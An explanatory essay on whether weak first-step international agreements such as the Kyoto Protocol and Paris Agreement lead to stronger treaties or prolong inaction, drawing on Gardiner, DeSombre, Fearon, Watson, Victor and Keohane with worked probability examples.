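# Weak First-Step Agreements: Do They Lead to Stronger Ones or Prolong Delay?

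## What counts as a weak first agreement, and what the dispute is about

A weak first agreement is an early international agreement that addresses a serious danger but requires little of the governments that join it. It typically names the danger, sets out principles, records some promises and fixes a date for the next meeting. Governments have made early agreements of this kind, or close to it, on air pollution, nuclear tests, human rights, forests, climate change and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Defenders see such an agreement as the start of a process that leads to stronger ones. Critics reply that it makes further delay easier by letting governments appear to act.

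### The exchange over Kyoto

Two scholars debated this question in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs* in early 2004, focusing on the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. The treaty required industrialised countries to bring their greenhouse gas emissions to roughly 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The United States withdrew its support in March 2001. The other countries settled the remaining rules later that year, making large concessions to Russia and Japan. Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that the delegates could now look their children in the eye.

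The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol* (2004) that Kyoto was much too weak, although many critics at the time called it too demanding. He wrote that it was at best a wait-and-see policy for the people then alive, and at worst a sham whose "comfortable illusion" of progress was itself an obstacle to solving the problem. He traced the weakness to the structure of climate change, in which one generation benefits from using energy and later generations bear most of the damage.

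In a survey of climate ethics, Gardiner (2004) cited the figures behind the charge. According to a 2002 analysis, the participating countries could comply in full and still emit 9 percent more in 2012 than in 2000. If economic growth stayed slow, that would be at least as much as forecasters expected them to emit with no new climate policy.

The international relations scholar Elizabeth DeSombre replied in the same issue with *Global Warming: More Common Than Tragic* (2004). She granted that climate change is a hard case, with uncertain science, distant benefits and a temptation for every country to leave the work to others. But governments had already cooperated to protect the ozone layer, and DeSombre took cooperation over such long periods as a sign that people calculate their advantage less narrowly than game theorists suppose. She argued that successful cooperation starts with small,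 seemingly inconsequential measures that set up institutions and a scientific process, which later leads to much larger efforts. She therefore thought that anyone worried about Kyoto's weakness should try to persuade the United States to join. She called Gardiner's scepticism "unwarranted", as quoted in Gardiner's *We Never Had Paris* (2026).

So DeSombre and Gardiner largely agreed that Kyoto would do little by itself, but disagreed about what it would lead to. Hasselmann and colleagues (2003), writing in *Science*, shared DeSombre's view and called Kyoto a historic first step that would give governments practice with the instruments of climate policy. *Eyes Wide Shut on Global Warming*, a Project Syndicate column on the economics of the treaty, sided with Gardiner and rejected the excuse that Kyoto was at least a start.

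Gardiner had anticipated the first-step defence. In a note to his article, he asked why there was not greater urgency about the next step if governments saw Kyoto as a necessary first one. The question is fair, though a government may lack urgency for reasons unrelated to the treaty. DeSombre's case also has a weakness, since it relies heavily on ozone. Her notes cite her own earlier article, whose title calls the experience of the ozone treaty "particularly remarkable and remarkably particular", which suggests she knew it was not an ordinary precedent.

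### Depth, and the two names for a weak agreement

*Depth* is how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. A *weak*, or shallow, agreement has little depth. A *strong* agreement is deep enough to deal with the danger it is meant to address. An agreement can be neither weak nor strong if it changes its parties' conduct a good deal but not enough to deal with that danger.

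Depth is different from compliance. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, but argued that this is often because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. In the 1990s, for example, many rich countries announced that they would hold their emissions in 2000 to the 1990 level. Gardiner notes that only the European Union looked likely to manage it. Britain and Germany had cut their emissions sharply for economic reasons unrelated to the climate, so for them the target had no depth.

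Many weak first agreements are *framework conventions*, treaties that set aims and procedures and leave binding duties to later treaties, called *protocols*. The best-known case is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. *Contrasting approaches*, a paper comparing the ozone and climate treaties, describes Kyoto as a protocol to supplement the convention. Strictly, then, the convention was the first step on climate and Kyoto was the second. Defenders still called Kyoto a first step, and later said the same of the Paris Agreement of 2015. Gardiner complains that after thirty years governments cannot go on defending everything as a first step.

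A *stepping stone* is a weak agreement that makes a strong one more likely, or earlier, than it would otherwise have been. A *shadow solution* is Gardiner's term for a measure that those with power present as an answer to the real problem but that serves their own limited concerns. An agreement can be both, although people in this debate often treat the two as opposites, because the first term describes an agreement's effects and the second describes whose interests it serves and how leaders present it. Leaders might sign a text for the sake of appearances and find ten years later that its secretariat and reporting rules have made a real treaty easier. Gardiner himself sees some merit in the idea that Paris could serve as a rallying point, a "positive illusion", but argues that its design does more harm than good. Some weak agreements are surely neither, such as those that people sign in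 good faith but that lead to nothing.

### Weak content and weak legal force

A weak agreement may or may not be legally binding. At Paris, negotiators replaced "shall" with "should" in the sentence on developed countries' emission targets, which reduced its legal force without changing its content. An agreement can also be legally binding but require little, and Kyoto came close to this if the 2002 forecast was right.

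Agreements can also be more or less legally binding. Under the Kyoto rules, a country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. As Gardiner points out, the country could allow for this penalty when it negotiated its next target. The rules were binding only on countries that ratified a separate amendment. Any party that had belonged for three years could leave on a year's notice.

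Conversely, an arrangement with hardly any rules can achieve a great deal. Gardiner cites the economist Thomas Schelling's account of how European governments divided American aid under the Marshall Plan after the Second World War. They had no formula or fixed criteria. Each government made its claim on whatever grounds it liked, the others cross-examined it, and if they reached no consensus, a committee of two decided. This worked, but every government was there to receive money, and negotiations over how to share sacrifices may go differently.

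### The comparison that matters

How we judge a weak agreement depends on what we compare it with. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, Gardiner measures the climate agreements against their own objective, which is to prevent dangerous climate change. He likens their defenders to a coach who promises a championship and then, with the season lost, claims credit for beating a couple of weak teams. His standard is a reasonable way to decide whether the danger is under control, but to decide whether an agreement helped, we have to compare the results with what would have happened under a different agreement or none.

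In a hypothetical example, a group of countries needs a strong agreement on some pollutant and has a 5 percent chance of reaching one in any given year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of reaching the agreement within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or one minus the chance of failing in all *n* years. Over 15 years, this gives 54 percent. Now suppose the countries sign a weak agreement at the start, and that it either doubles or halves the yearly chance.

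| | Yearly chance of a strong agreement | Probability within 15 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weak agreement | 5% | 54% | 20 years |
| Weak agreement doubles the chance | 10% | 79% | 10 years |
| Weak agreement halves the chance | 2.5% | 32% | 40 years |

The weak agreement's direct benefit also counts. Suppose the pollutant does the same harm every year through the year a strong agreement is signed, and none after that. Over the 15 years, people can then expect 10.7 years of harm without the weak agreement, and 12.6 years with one that halves the yearly chance of a strong agreement. If the weak agreement cuts the yearly harm by more than about 15 percent, people are better off with it over that period, despite the delay. The cut needed is larger over longer periods, and over an unlimited period it would have to exceed 50 percent, because the average wait doubles.

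The effect can also change over time. A weak agreement might halve the yearly chance of a strong one for five years, while ministers cite it as evidence that they have acted, and then double the original chance for the next ten, once the new institutions are working. The probability of having reached a strong agreement would be 12 percent after five years, compared with 23 percent without the weak one, and 69 percent after 15 years, compared with 54 percent. Critics and defenders could therefore both be right if they judge the weak agreement at different times.

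### Why the order of events proves little

When a strong agreement follows a weak one twelve years later, the sequence alone doesn't show that the weak one led to it. In the example, countries reach a strong agreement within 15 years more often than not with no weak agreement at all, and about a third of the time even when a weak agreement hinders them. The lack of a strong agreement doesn't show that the weak one failed to help, either. Even if a weak agreement doubles the yearly chance of a strong one, the countries still have no strong agreement after 15 years in about one case in five.

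A single history still provides some evidence. Suppose an observer initially thinks a weak agreement is equally likely to double or halve the yearly chance of a strong one. If a strong agreement arrives within the 15 years, the observer should put the probability that the weak one helped at about 72 percent. If none arrives, the probability that it hindered rises to about 77 percent. These shifts are modest, and they depend on knowing the original yearly chance, here 5 percent, which nobody knows in real cases.

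Comparing many cases would help if governments did not choose which agreements to sign. They may settle for a weak agreement because the problem is intractable, in which case a long delay was likely whatever they signed. Or they may sign because they are about to act anyway, in which case the agreement did little to cause the quick success that follows. Downs and colleagues warned of this problem in research on compliance, where they thought such selection had dangerously contaminated the advice that scholars drew from accurate observations.

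Crediting a weak agreement with progress and blaming it for delay both require evidence that the agreement caused the outcome. When a 2023 United Nations review credited the Paris Agreement with lower forecasts of warming, Gardiner answered that correlation is not causation, and that countries often pledge what they already expect to do. He was right to ask for more evidence. In his 2004 survey, he attributed Kyoto's failure to energy interests, confusion over the science and the costs, weak international institutions, the conduct of the United States and the conflict between generations. Any of these could have held back a strong climate treaty even if nobody had ever signed a weak one.

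### Three questions for every case

Assessing each historical case therefore means finding out what the weak agreement changed, what else changed in the meantime, and what alternative was available.

Answering the first question means looking for concrete changes that people can trace to the agreement, such as a monitoring network, a regular meeting, a new ministry or a fall in public concern. We would expect institutions and better science if DeSombre is right, and politicians citing the agreement as a reason to do no more if Gardiner is right. The same case may provide both kinds of evidence.

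Other changes can produce or prevent a strong agreement regardless of the weak one. A cheap substitute may come on the market, a disaster may frighten voters, or an election may bring to power a government hostile to an agreement. The more such changes occur between the weak agreement and the eventual outcome, the less of that outcome we can attribute to the weak agreement.

The alternative to a weak agreement is usually the hardest part to establish, and much of the dispute over Kyoto was about what that alternative was. Olivier Deleuze, Belgium's energy minister, said in 2001 that he preferred "an imperfect agreement that is living" to a perfect one that does not exist, which assumes that the only alternative to Kyoto was no agreement. Gardiner remained sceptical of Kyoto mainly because he thought the world could have done better, and he pointed out that the ozone treaty allowed for trade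 sanctions while Kyoto did not. A stronger Kyoto is conceivable, since governments had accepted sanctions over a different problem. To show that one was available, he would also need evidence that some governments had proposed it and that enough of the others would have signed.

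## Three reasons a weak agreement may lead to a stronger one

Scholars have offered three main explanations of how small measures might lead to larger ones, as DeSombre claims they do. Incrementalists think small steps give governments reason to trust one another, and the information and staff they need to do more. Scholars of norms think a publicly stated standard can change conduct even when nobody enforces it. Others doubt governments will ever conclude a single strong treaty and hope many partial agreements can achieve the same result.

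### Why governments might start small

A strong agreement is hard to reach partly because governments expect it to last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that governments must agree on terms before they can enforce them. In his model, two governments prefer different deals, but each prefers either deal to none. Each holds out, even though delay harms it, in the hope that the other will give way. Earlier theorists had stressed that governments with a long future together have more to lose from cheating, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. Fearon agreed but added that a long future also makes better terms worth more, so governments may hold out longer for them.

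Suppose one deal is worth *x* a year to the first government and 1 − *x* to the second, and the other deal is worth *y* and 1 − *y*, with *x* larger than *y*. Without a deal, the governments lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ a year, and they discount the future at a rate *r*. If they don't settle at once, their average wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, each government loses 5 a year without a deal, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The average wait is one year, and the governments have about a 63 percent chance of settling within that year. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait. If instead the two deals are closer together, with *x* at 0.75 and *y* at 0.25, the average wait falls to just under six months.

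Fearon argued that governments may find it harder to agree on a set of rules when they expect those rules to be stronger. Governments in a hurry therefore have a reason to start with an agreement that will soon expire or that leaves little to argue over.

But the hard bargaining returns when the parties try to go further. Fearon thought a standing forum could help then, because past bargains suggest where to settle and nobody wants to be blamed for a breakdown. His examples from world trade talks are mixed. In 1967, negotiators made the key concessions just before the American delegation's authority expired. Two rounds later, American and European negotiators let three such deadlines pass, mainly because of farm subsidies.

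### What a trial can reveal

Incrementalists also expect small steps to build trust. Suppose a government gains 10 from full cooperation if its partner is honest and loses 20 if the partner cheats. If *p* is the chance that the partner is honest, the government's expected gain is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. When *p* is 50 percent, the government can expect to lose 5, so it should refuse.

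Now suppose the two governments first try cooperating at one tenth of the stakes, and that this trial reveals whether the partner is honest. If the partner is honest, the government gains 1 from the trial and then 10 from full cooperation. If the partner cheats, the government loses 2 and walks away. With even odds of an honest partner, the expected gain is 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of an honest partner is above about 15 percent. If a trial at one hundredth of the stakes still reveals the partner's type, a chance of about 2 percent is enough.

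In *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), the economist Joel Watson reached a similar result in a more general setting. He studied partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes of their relationship together and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes as they go. Two honest partners can end up cooperating no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

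The argument works only if dishonest partners cheat during the trial, and a patient one may wait. Suppose that cheating brings 15 at full stakes and 1.5 in the trial, while honouring the trial brings 1. A dishonest partner who expects full cooperation to follow will honour the trial and cheat later for 15. If every dishonest partner does this, the chance that the partner is honest is still 50 percent after the trial, and full cooperation is still not worth the risk.

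A careful government would foresee this and hold back. With these payoffs and no discounting, half the cheats honour the trial in equilibrium. An honoured trial then raises the chance that the partner is honest to exactly two thirds, and the government goes on to full cooperation only one time in thirty. Its expected gain falls from 4.5 to 0.25. An honest partner also loses, because it almost never gets beyond the trial.

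Part of the trouble is the jump from a tenth of the stakes to all of them, which gives a cheat a reason to wait. *Starting Small*, an experimental study of a prisoners' dilemma played twice, starts from the idea that the second stage should have larger stakes than the first, "but not too much larger". How quickly partners learn whether the other is honest also depends on the rules. Honest and dishonest partners separate quickly in Watson's work on commitment, but more slowly in the arrangement that *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson 1999) singles out by requiring that it survive renegotiation. Governments renegotiate all the time, so the slower case is probably closer to theirs.

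### Agreements that cost nothing

If an agreement requires no sacrifice from its parties, governments will sign it whether or not they mean to act, so their signatures don't show which ones do. For a step to raise the estimated chance that a partner is honest from 50 percent to two thirds, honest governments must be at least twice as likely as dishonest ones to take it.

Suppose that 90 percent of honest governments would open their factories to inspectors, and 30 percent of dishonest ones would. If we initially think a government is 50 percent likely to be honest, its accepting inspection should raise that estimate to 75 percent, and its refusing should lower it to 12.5 percent. The inspection can be inexpensive, but a government with something to hide must have more to lose from it. Refusing to sign even an agreement that requires nothing can also be informative, since a government that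 won't agree to a statement of principle is unlikely to accept binding cuts.

A trial also has to resemble what comes after it. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms in rich countries that place a small order with a supplier in a poorer country before deciding on a large investment. A buyer learns more the closer the trial order is to the product it will eventually want in bulk. Trials take time and money, so they suit middling prospects. The buyer should invest at once in a very good prospect and look elsewhere if the prospect is poor. Starting small is also more likely when new partners are expensive to find, and governments are an extreme case because a country that needs China's cooperation has no substitute for it. But attending a summit has little in common with closing a coal mine, so a summit declaration is poor evidence of whether a government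 will later close one.

Based on his model, Fearon expected governments to avoid bargaining, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or agree to something vague for political purposes if they thought they could not monitor or enforce a serious agreement. He thought some of the vague texts might be framework agreements that structure later talks, so the same wording could be either preparation or show. According to Fearon, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles used arms control talks in the 1950s more to win over public opinion than to reach agreements.

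### Information and capacity

A weak agreement can help countries prepare for a stronger one even if their governments suspect each other of bad faith. A country has to measure its emissions before it can plan to cut them, and officials who compile the figures for a weak treaty can use the same methods under a strong one. This may be the most dependable part of the argument for starting with a weak agreement, but it applies only if that agreement includes some actual work, such as measuring or reporting.

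Magill (2016), in *Could Baby Steps Be the Best Global Climate Strategy?*, reported a similar argument from the political scientist David Victor. Victor expected opposition to strict climate policy to fade as people tested new technologies and learned what deep cuts really cost. He also said that because countries choose which agreements to join, steps have to stay close to what governments are willing and able to do.

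Knowledge and equipment can also come from outside a weak agreement. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign arms inspectors in the 1950s. As Fearon recounts, satellites later made it possible to check limits on missiles without sending anyone in, which allowed serious bargaining over those limits. The two sides owed that advance to technology rather than to trust built through small agreements.

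Small steps also take time. Stacy VanDeveer, another political scientist, told Magill that small steps would make serious progress on climate change only if they came faster. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, found that a gradual approach sometimes leaves the parties with less in total than an all-or-nothing choice would. If the danger grows while governments learn about each other, the harm from going slowly grows too.

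### How a government's words can bind it

A government that signs an agreement that requires nothing new of it has still endorsed a standard. Defenders of norm-building hope the standard will matter later, because they think a stated standard comes to shape conduct through expectation, criticism and habit.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how this might happen in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments to adopt a standard. Once enough have joined, often about a third of all states, a "cascade" begins, and many of the rest follow quickly because they want to be respectable members of international society. Finally, officials and professionals take the standard for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink used the ban on landmines as an example. About 60 governments supported a ban in May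 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. But the treaty was binding, so the case is better evidence that cascades happen than that weak agreements start them.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, gave reasons why governments might keep promises without the threat of punishment. They argued that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, so it is a working assumption either that states usually keep their word or that they break it whenever it suits them. They preferred the first assumption, and thought breaches often have causes other than calculated advantage, such as ambiguous wording or a lack of money and staff. On this view, the other parties will often do better to clarify the rules and offer help than to punish. They also need only an acceptable overall level of compliance, and can change what they consider acceptable over time.

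Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations. He found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which the United States seriously questioned whether to honour an inconvenient commitment. That number is low, but it would also be low if governments seldom made inconvenient promises, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

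Once a government signs an agreement, it usually has to argue that its conduct meets the standard, rather than say that the problem is not its concern. Opposition parties, journalists, courts and other governments can then quote its own words to dispute that argument. The officials involved may also feel bound. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who wrote that early meetings under the postwar trade agreement resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it. Breaking rules they had helped to write would have embarrassed them personally. This effect presumably weakened as they retired.

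In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal asked why governments so often choose *soft law*, meaning arrangements that are less binding or less precise than a full treaty, or that give an outside body less power to interpret them. Governments find soft law easier to agree on, give up less independence by accepting it, and can use it to learn about a problem whose consequences they can't yet predict. Soft law can lead to harder law, but Abbott and Snidal thought governments often prefer it for its own sake. If so, many governments that sign a soft agreement have no plan to go further, and any later progress will depend on the people who hold them to it.

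Critics need something definite to quote and a place where they can safely quote it. A government can guard against criticism by keeping the text vague or by silencing critics at home. Much of the evidence on how often declarations change conduct despite these tactics concerns human rights.

Governments can also get into the habit of meeting a standard that is too low. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that members of the International Whaling Convention fully complied with its commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The governments' sense of obligation did not prevent this, because they felt obliged to follow those same quotas.

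### Many partial agreements

Victor and Keohane (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, doubted that governments would ever build a comprehensive system of climate rules. There was already a *regime complex*, a loosely linked set of institutions with no single authority above them. It included the 1992 climate convention, the World Bank, the G20 group of large economies, scientific assessments and deals between pairs of countries.

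Victor and Keohane attributed this partly to the variety of the problems, which were too different for almost any single institution to cover. A comprehensive treaty would also have required concessions that many governments thought too great, and governments that had already invested in one body were reluctant to move to another. They argued that a good regime complex could do better than any politically possible comprehensive system, because governments could adapt its parts separately.

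*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* gives six criteria for a good regime complex, according to a summary by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another |
| Accountability | Others can hold the parties to standards and penalise failure |
| Effectiveness | The rules are appropriate, and parties comply with them reasonably well |
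| Determinacy | The rules are clear and certain enough to support costly long-term investment |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would destroy or fundamentally change the arrangement |
| Epistemic quality | The rules fit scientific knowledge, managers answer for following them, and both the rules and the means of accountability can change |

They judged that the existing climate complex ranked low on all six criteria. They also warned that scattered institutions can produce chaos and give more parties a chance to block action, and that the resulting gridlock deters investment. Governments would therefore have to build a complex that meets the criteria, which might take as much political effort as some treaties do.

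*Making the Paris Process More Effective* (Sabel and Victor, 2016) describes a method called experimentalist governance, which suits problems that governments agree are urgent but do not know how to solve. The parties set a provisional goal and let firms, officials or local groups try different ways of reaching it, as long as they report the results. Peers compare the results, drop what failed and copy what worked. The parties then tighten, relax or extend the goal and begin again. Sabel and Victor thought that direct bargaining over a single treaty made more sense where governments already know what they want and how to get it.

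A party that dislikes the likely answer can stall, so the method also needs what Sabel and Victor call a *penalty default*, a drastic sanction for those who persistently refuse to share information in good faith, such as exclusion from a valuable market. This sanction is the hardest part to put in place, because if all the parties could agree on it, they would already be close to a strong agreement. A few powerful countries can sometimes impose one instead, and Sabel and Victor say that such pressure, combined with legal standards and public criticism, led other countries to protect wildlife better. They saw too little serious review in the process that led to Paris. They wrote that decentralisation could turn into "chaos and inaction that masquerades as real policy" without good information on what the smaller efforts achieved.

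Thomas Hale's *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) is more optimistic. He argued that cutting emissions differs from the textbook problem in which everyone waits for others to pay, because many cuts bring local benefits, some governments care enough to move first, and early action makes later action cheaper. The main task is then to get the first efforts started. An agreement can help by allowing modest and unequal contributions and calling for new ones at regular intervals. The argument depends on all those conditions. If early action does not lower the cost for those who follow, reluctant governments will remain reluctant. If the cost would have fallen anyway, the agreement deserves little credit for later cuts.

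Keohane and Victor returned to the subject in 2016, in the article that prompted Magill's report. They argued that small steps are essential, citing trade, where governments first cut the highest tariffs, largely out of self-interest. Exporters gained from the cuts and pressed for more, and governments eventually accepted binding rules and a system for settling disputes.

Keohane and Victor were much less impressed by the record on climate. They called it *organized hypocrisy*, a term from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, because governments had talked a lot and done little. Countries tend to choose shallow cooperation, they wrote, because it serves their interests without enforcement, but they may then miss most of the possible gains. They estimated that perhaps a quarter or less of world emissions came from places that act mainly to protect the global climate. Other governments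 wanted cleaner air at home, new industries, financial help or a better reputation. These motives can support some cuts, but Keohane and Victor judged that the Paris pledges fell far short of what was needed and that governments would not go much further without new incentives.

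## How a weak agreement may prolong inaction

Keohane and Victor thought that governments choose shallow cooperation because it serves their interests. In his theory of shadow solutions, Gardiner focuses on whose interests it serves. He argues that leaders can reach an agreement that suits the people now in power, leave most of the danger to later generations, and announce that they have dealt with it. Political scientists and economists have described other ways weak agreements may prolong inaction that do not depend on Gardiner's ethical claims.

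### How costs pass to later generations

Gardiner begins with a simplified model in which groups of people live one after another without overlapping. Each group cares only about what happens in its own time, and can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Each can do something that brings it a modest benefit but severely harms every group that follows.

Suppose the benefit is 1 and the harm to each later group is 3. The first group gains 1. The second gains 1 but loses 3, which leaves it at −2. The third ends up at −5 and the fourth at −8. Every group after the first would be better off if all the groups held back, but none has a selfish reason to do so, because each gains 1 by carrying on, no matter what earlier groups did. In an ordinary negotiation, people who stand to lose can offer something in return or threaten to retaliate, but later groups can't do either because they have not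 yet been born. Gardiner calls this problem the *tyranny of the contemporary* and thinks any reasonable ethical theory would condemn it.

Real generations overlap, and most parents care about their children, so Gardiner says the problem usually arises in impure forms. He thinks climate change is one example. According to figures he cites from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, between 15 and 40 percent of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years. He also lists nuclear waste, nuclear proliferation and intensive agriculture. The argument is weaker for a danger that would strike within a few years, because the decision-makers would suffer from it themselves.

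A generation that passes on burdens in this way has a reason to hide the fact, even from itself. Gardiner calls the resulting distortions in how people think and talk *moral corruption*. His examples include unreasonable doubt about the science, selective attention, complacency and extravagant praise for agreements that turn out to be far too weak.

In *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"* (2026), the philosopher Marion Hourdequin offers a more charitable explanation for some of this behaviour. She describes people who sincerely want strong climate policy but also value things that conflict with it, such as taking their children to distant sports competitions. She calls this *moral ambivalence*. We would expect weak agreements under either explanation, so we can't tell from an agreement's weakness which one is right.

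### Three versions of the same problem

Theorists often describe climate talks as a problem in which each country wants everyone to cut emissions but would rather leave the work to others. Gardiner points out that this assumes every government acts for all its citizens, including those not yet born. He distinguishes three versions of the problem, depending on whom the leaders serve.

| Version | Whose interests leaders serve | How far ahead they look |
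|---|---|---|
| Stewardship | All present and future citizens | Indefinitely |
| Generational bias | Present citizens, perhaps mainly the older and more powerful | Their own lifetimes |
| Elite bias | Political and economic leaders themselves | The next few elections or business cycles |

Governments can solve one version of the problem without solving the others. In a hypothetical example, ten identical countries emit the same pollutant. Each percentage point a country cuts from its emissions gives people now alive a benefit of 1, spread evenly across the ten countries, and gives people born later a benefit of 4. The cost to the country rises steadily with each point, from 0.1 for the first to 1 for the tenth and 5 for the fiftieth.

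A government acting alone for its living citizens counts only the 0.1 of benefit they receive from each point cut, so it stops at a cut of 1 percent. If the ten governments negotiate for everyone now alive, they count the full benefit of 1 per point and agree to cut 10 percent. If they also counted later generations, the benefit would be 5 per point and they would cut 50 percent.

The agreement to cut 10 percent has some depth, since each country would otherwise have cut only 1 percent. The negotiators may well be proud of overcoming the usual temptation to leave the work to others, but they have solved only the generational version of the problem, with a fifth of the cut that stewardship requires. If they announce a victory for future generations, they are claiming to have solved a problem that the agreement doesn't solve. Leaders who care only about the next election can make the same claim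 about a treaty that cuts nothing, provided it brings them favourable coverage.

Gardiner also expects the versions to call for different kinds of action. A policy biased towards older people would probably cut emissions less and would favour measures that help within a few decades, such as forty-year adaptation plans, military investment and *solar geoengineering* (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away).

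### Why some progress does not refute the theory

Gardiner expects shadow solutions to become more ambitious as the danger grows and the people in power age. In the example, suppose the damage gets closer, so that each percentage point of cuts is now worth 2 to people alive today. Governments will then agree to cut 20 percent, twice as much as before, even though they still ignore later generations.

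He described this pattern in a 2011 book, using a simple model with four generations of rich and powerful people. In the model, action is very weak between 1990 and 2009 and somewhat better but still modest between 2010 and 2029. Efforts to cut emissions improve again between 2030 and 2049, but the main push is in other areas, such as adaptation and military spending. The first period was already over when the book came out, so only the later ones are predictions. He also thought each improvement would give people an excuse, because they could admit to having done badly in the past and say they were getting better.

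Defenders of weak first steps also expect agreements to become stronger over time, so a gradual rise in ambition can't settle the dispute. Gardiner argues that the progress must be so substantial, and so clearly of the right kind, that calling the process a shadow solution is no longer plausible. He rejects the easier standards that reaching any agreement is itself a success and that an agreement succeeds as long as its goals remain conceivable.

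In 2004 he had already listed what he wanted from a successor to Kyoto. He wanted a tighter global cap on emissions that falls over time, the inclusion of all countries, no opt-out clauses, compliance rules tied to other matters such as trade and security, and a fair sharing of costs and benefits. These criteria make his standard more definite, but they describe a strong agreement, and a sincere first step might fail most of them.

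Gardiner doesn't say how much progress would be substantial, so he could dismiss a great deal of progress as too little. His requirement that progress be of the right kind is easier to test. If governments are serving only people now alive, they should not accept the cost of cuts that bring most of their benefits after those people are dead. In the example, a cut of 30 percent when each point is worth only 2 to the living would suggest that governments were giving some weight to later generations. Cheaper clean technology could also lead to a cut of that size, so an observer would have to check whether costs had fallen.

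### Gardiner's reply to the first-step defence

In his reply to people who defend climate agreements as first steps, Gardiner argues that shadow solutions also delay better ones. This is a further claim, because an agreement could be a shadow solution without causing delay. He sees no reason why a first step has to be weak, or why a weak one should work particularly well. He also rejects the defence that an agreement was the best that governments could do. He argues that we should acknowledge the limits of existing institutions, but that accepting those limits helps to preserve them, so that gradualism ends up protecting institutions that keep failing.

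Gardiner describes several ways a weak agreement might prolong inaction. Negotiations take up time and political attention, and they create rules and habits that someone must later undo. Elisa Morgera, the United Nations special rapporteur on climate change, has suggested that part of the resistance to reform may come from lawyers and negotiators who still sincerely believe in incremental change. Gardiner cites her remarks as a possible example of institutional lock-in. People who have spent their careers on a process may find it hard to imagine replacing it, even if none of them wants delay.

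Gardiner is right that a first step can be demanding, but a strong treaty can fail if nobody enforces it. Downs and colleagues report that arms control scholars regard the Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and that it also had the worst compliance problems. The treaty allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers weighed nearly 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

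The case for small first steps is better than Gardiner allows, because trials like those Watson modelled can help suspicious partners learn whether to trust each other. Gardiner's objection is much stronger against declarations that anyone can sign without giving anything up than against modest agreements that include inspections or require some sacrifice.

### If the alternative was no agreement

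A weak agreement can displace a strong one only if the strong one had some chance. In a reply that borrows Gardiner's title, *We never had Paris*, Dan Shahar and David Schmidtz (2026) argue that a strong climate accord was never within reach. They think diplomacy normally fails at problems this hard. Nobody is in a clear position to decide for powers such as the United States, China and India, and governments change, so one administration is praised for a promise that a later one has to keep.

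If they are right, a weak agreement can do less to reduce the chance of a strong one. In the first section's example, halving a 5 percent yearly chance of a strong agreement lowered the probability of reaching one within 15 years by 22 percentage points. If the yearly chance is only 1 percent, halving it lowers that probability from 14 to 7 percent. That reduction may still matter if the danger is grave enough.

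This objection does little to support the view that weak agreements are stepping stones. Shahar and Schmidtz expect progress to come mainly from new technology, local policy and people acting in their own interests. They note that the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from more than 43 percent in 1972 to fewer than 10 percent today, and they credit this mostly to economic growth, trade and medicine rather than to any global plan. If climate progress works the same way, weak accords do little harm and little good. But the comparison is imperfect, because a country that grows richer keeps much of the gain, while one that cuts emissions shares the benefit with the whole world.

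People's beliefs also partly determine what is politically possible. Hourdequin describes a habit of excusing the gap between one's values and one's conduct by insisting that there is no alternative. If every delegation assumes that the others will reject a strong proposal, none may bother to make one. She worries about Gardiner's pessimism for a similar reason. Some of her students accept his diagnosis and conclude that ethics has no place in climate policy and that countries can only bargain out of self-interest. On that view, poor countries might even have to pay rich ones to cut emissions, because the poor have the most at stake.

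Gardiner proposes instead a global constitutional convention to design institutions that protect future generations. Shahar and Schmidtz point out that it would face many of the same governments and the same obstacles. But a weak agreement might also displace things other than a strong treaty, such as a domestic law or a campaign for one. Researchers have run experiments to test this kind of *crowding out*, in which adopting a weak measure reduces people's support for a strong one.

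### Institutions without power

In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov describes a more deliberate way of preventing action. Governments create what he calls *empty institutions*, international bodies that they design not to deliver policy. These may have a name, a secretariat and regular meetings, but no power to make policy or carry it out. His examples include the United Nations forum on forests and the 2009 Copenhagen climate accord.

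According to Dimitrov, such institutions first help governments hide the failure of talks, because ministers who have founded a new forum can report a result instead of having to explain why they have none. Later, the institution takes the place of policy. When campaigners ask for a treaty, governments can answer that the forum is already dealing with the matter.

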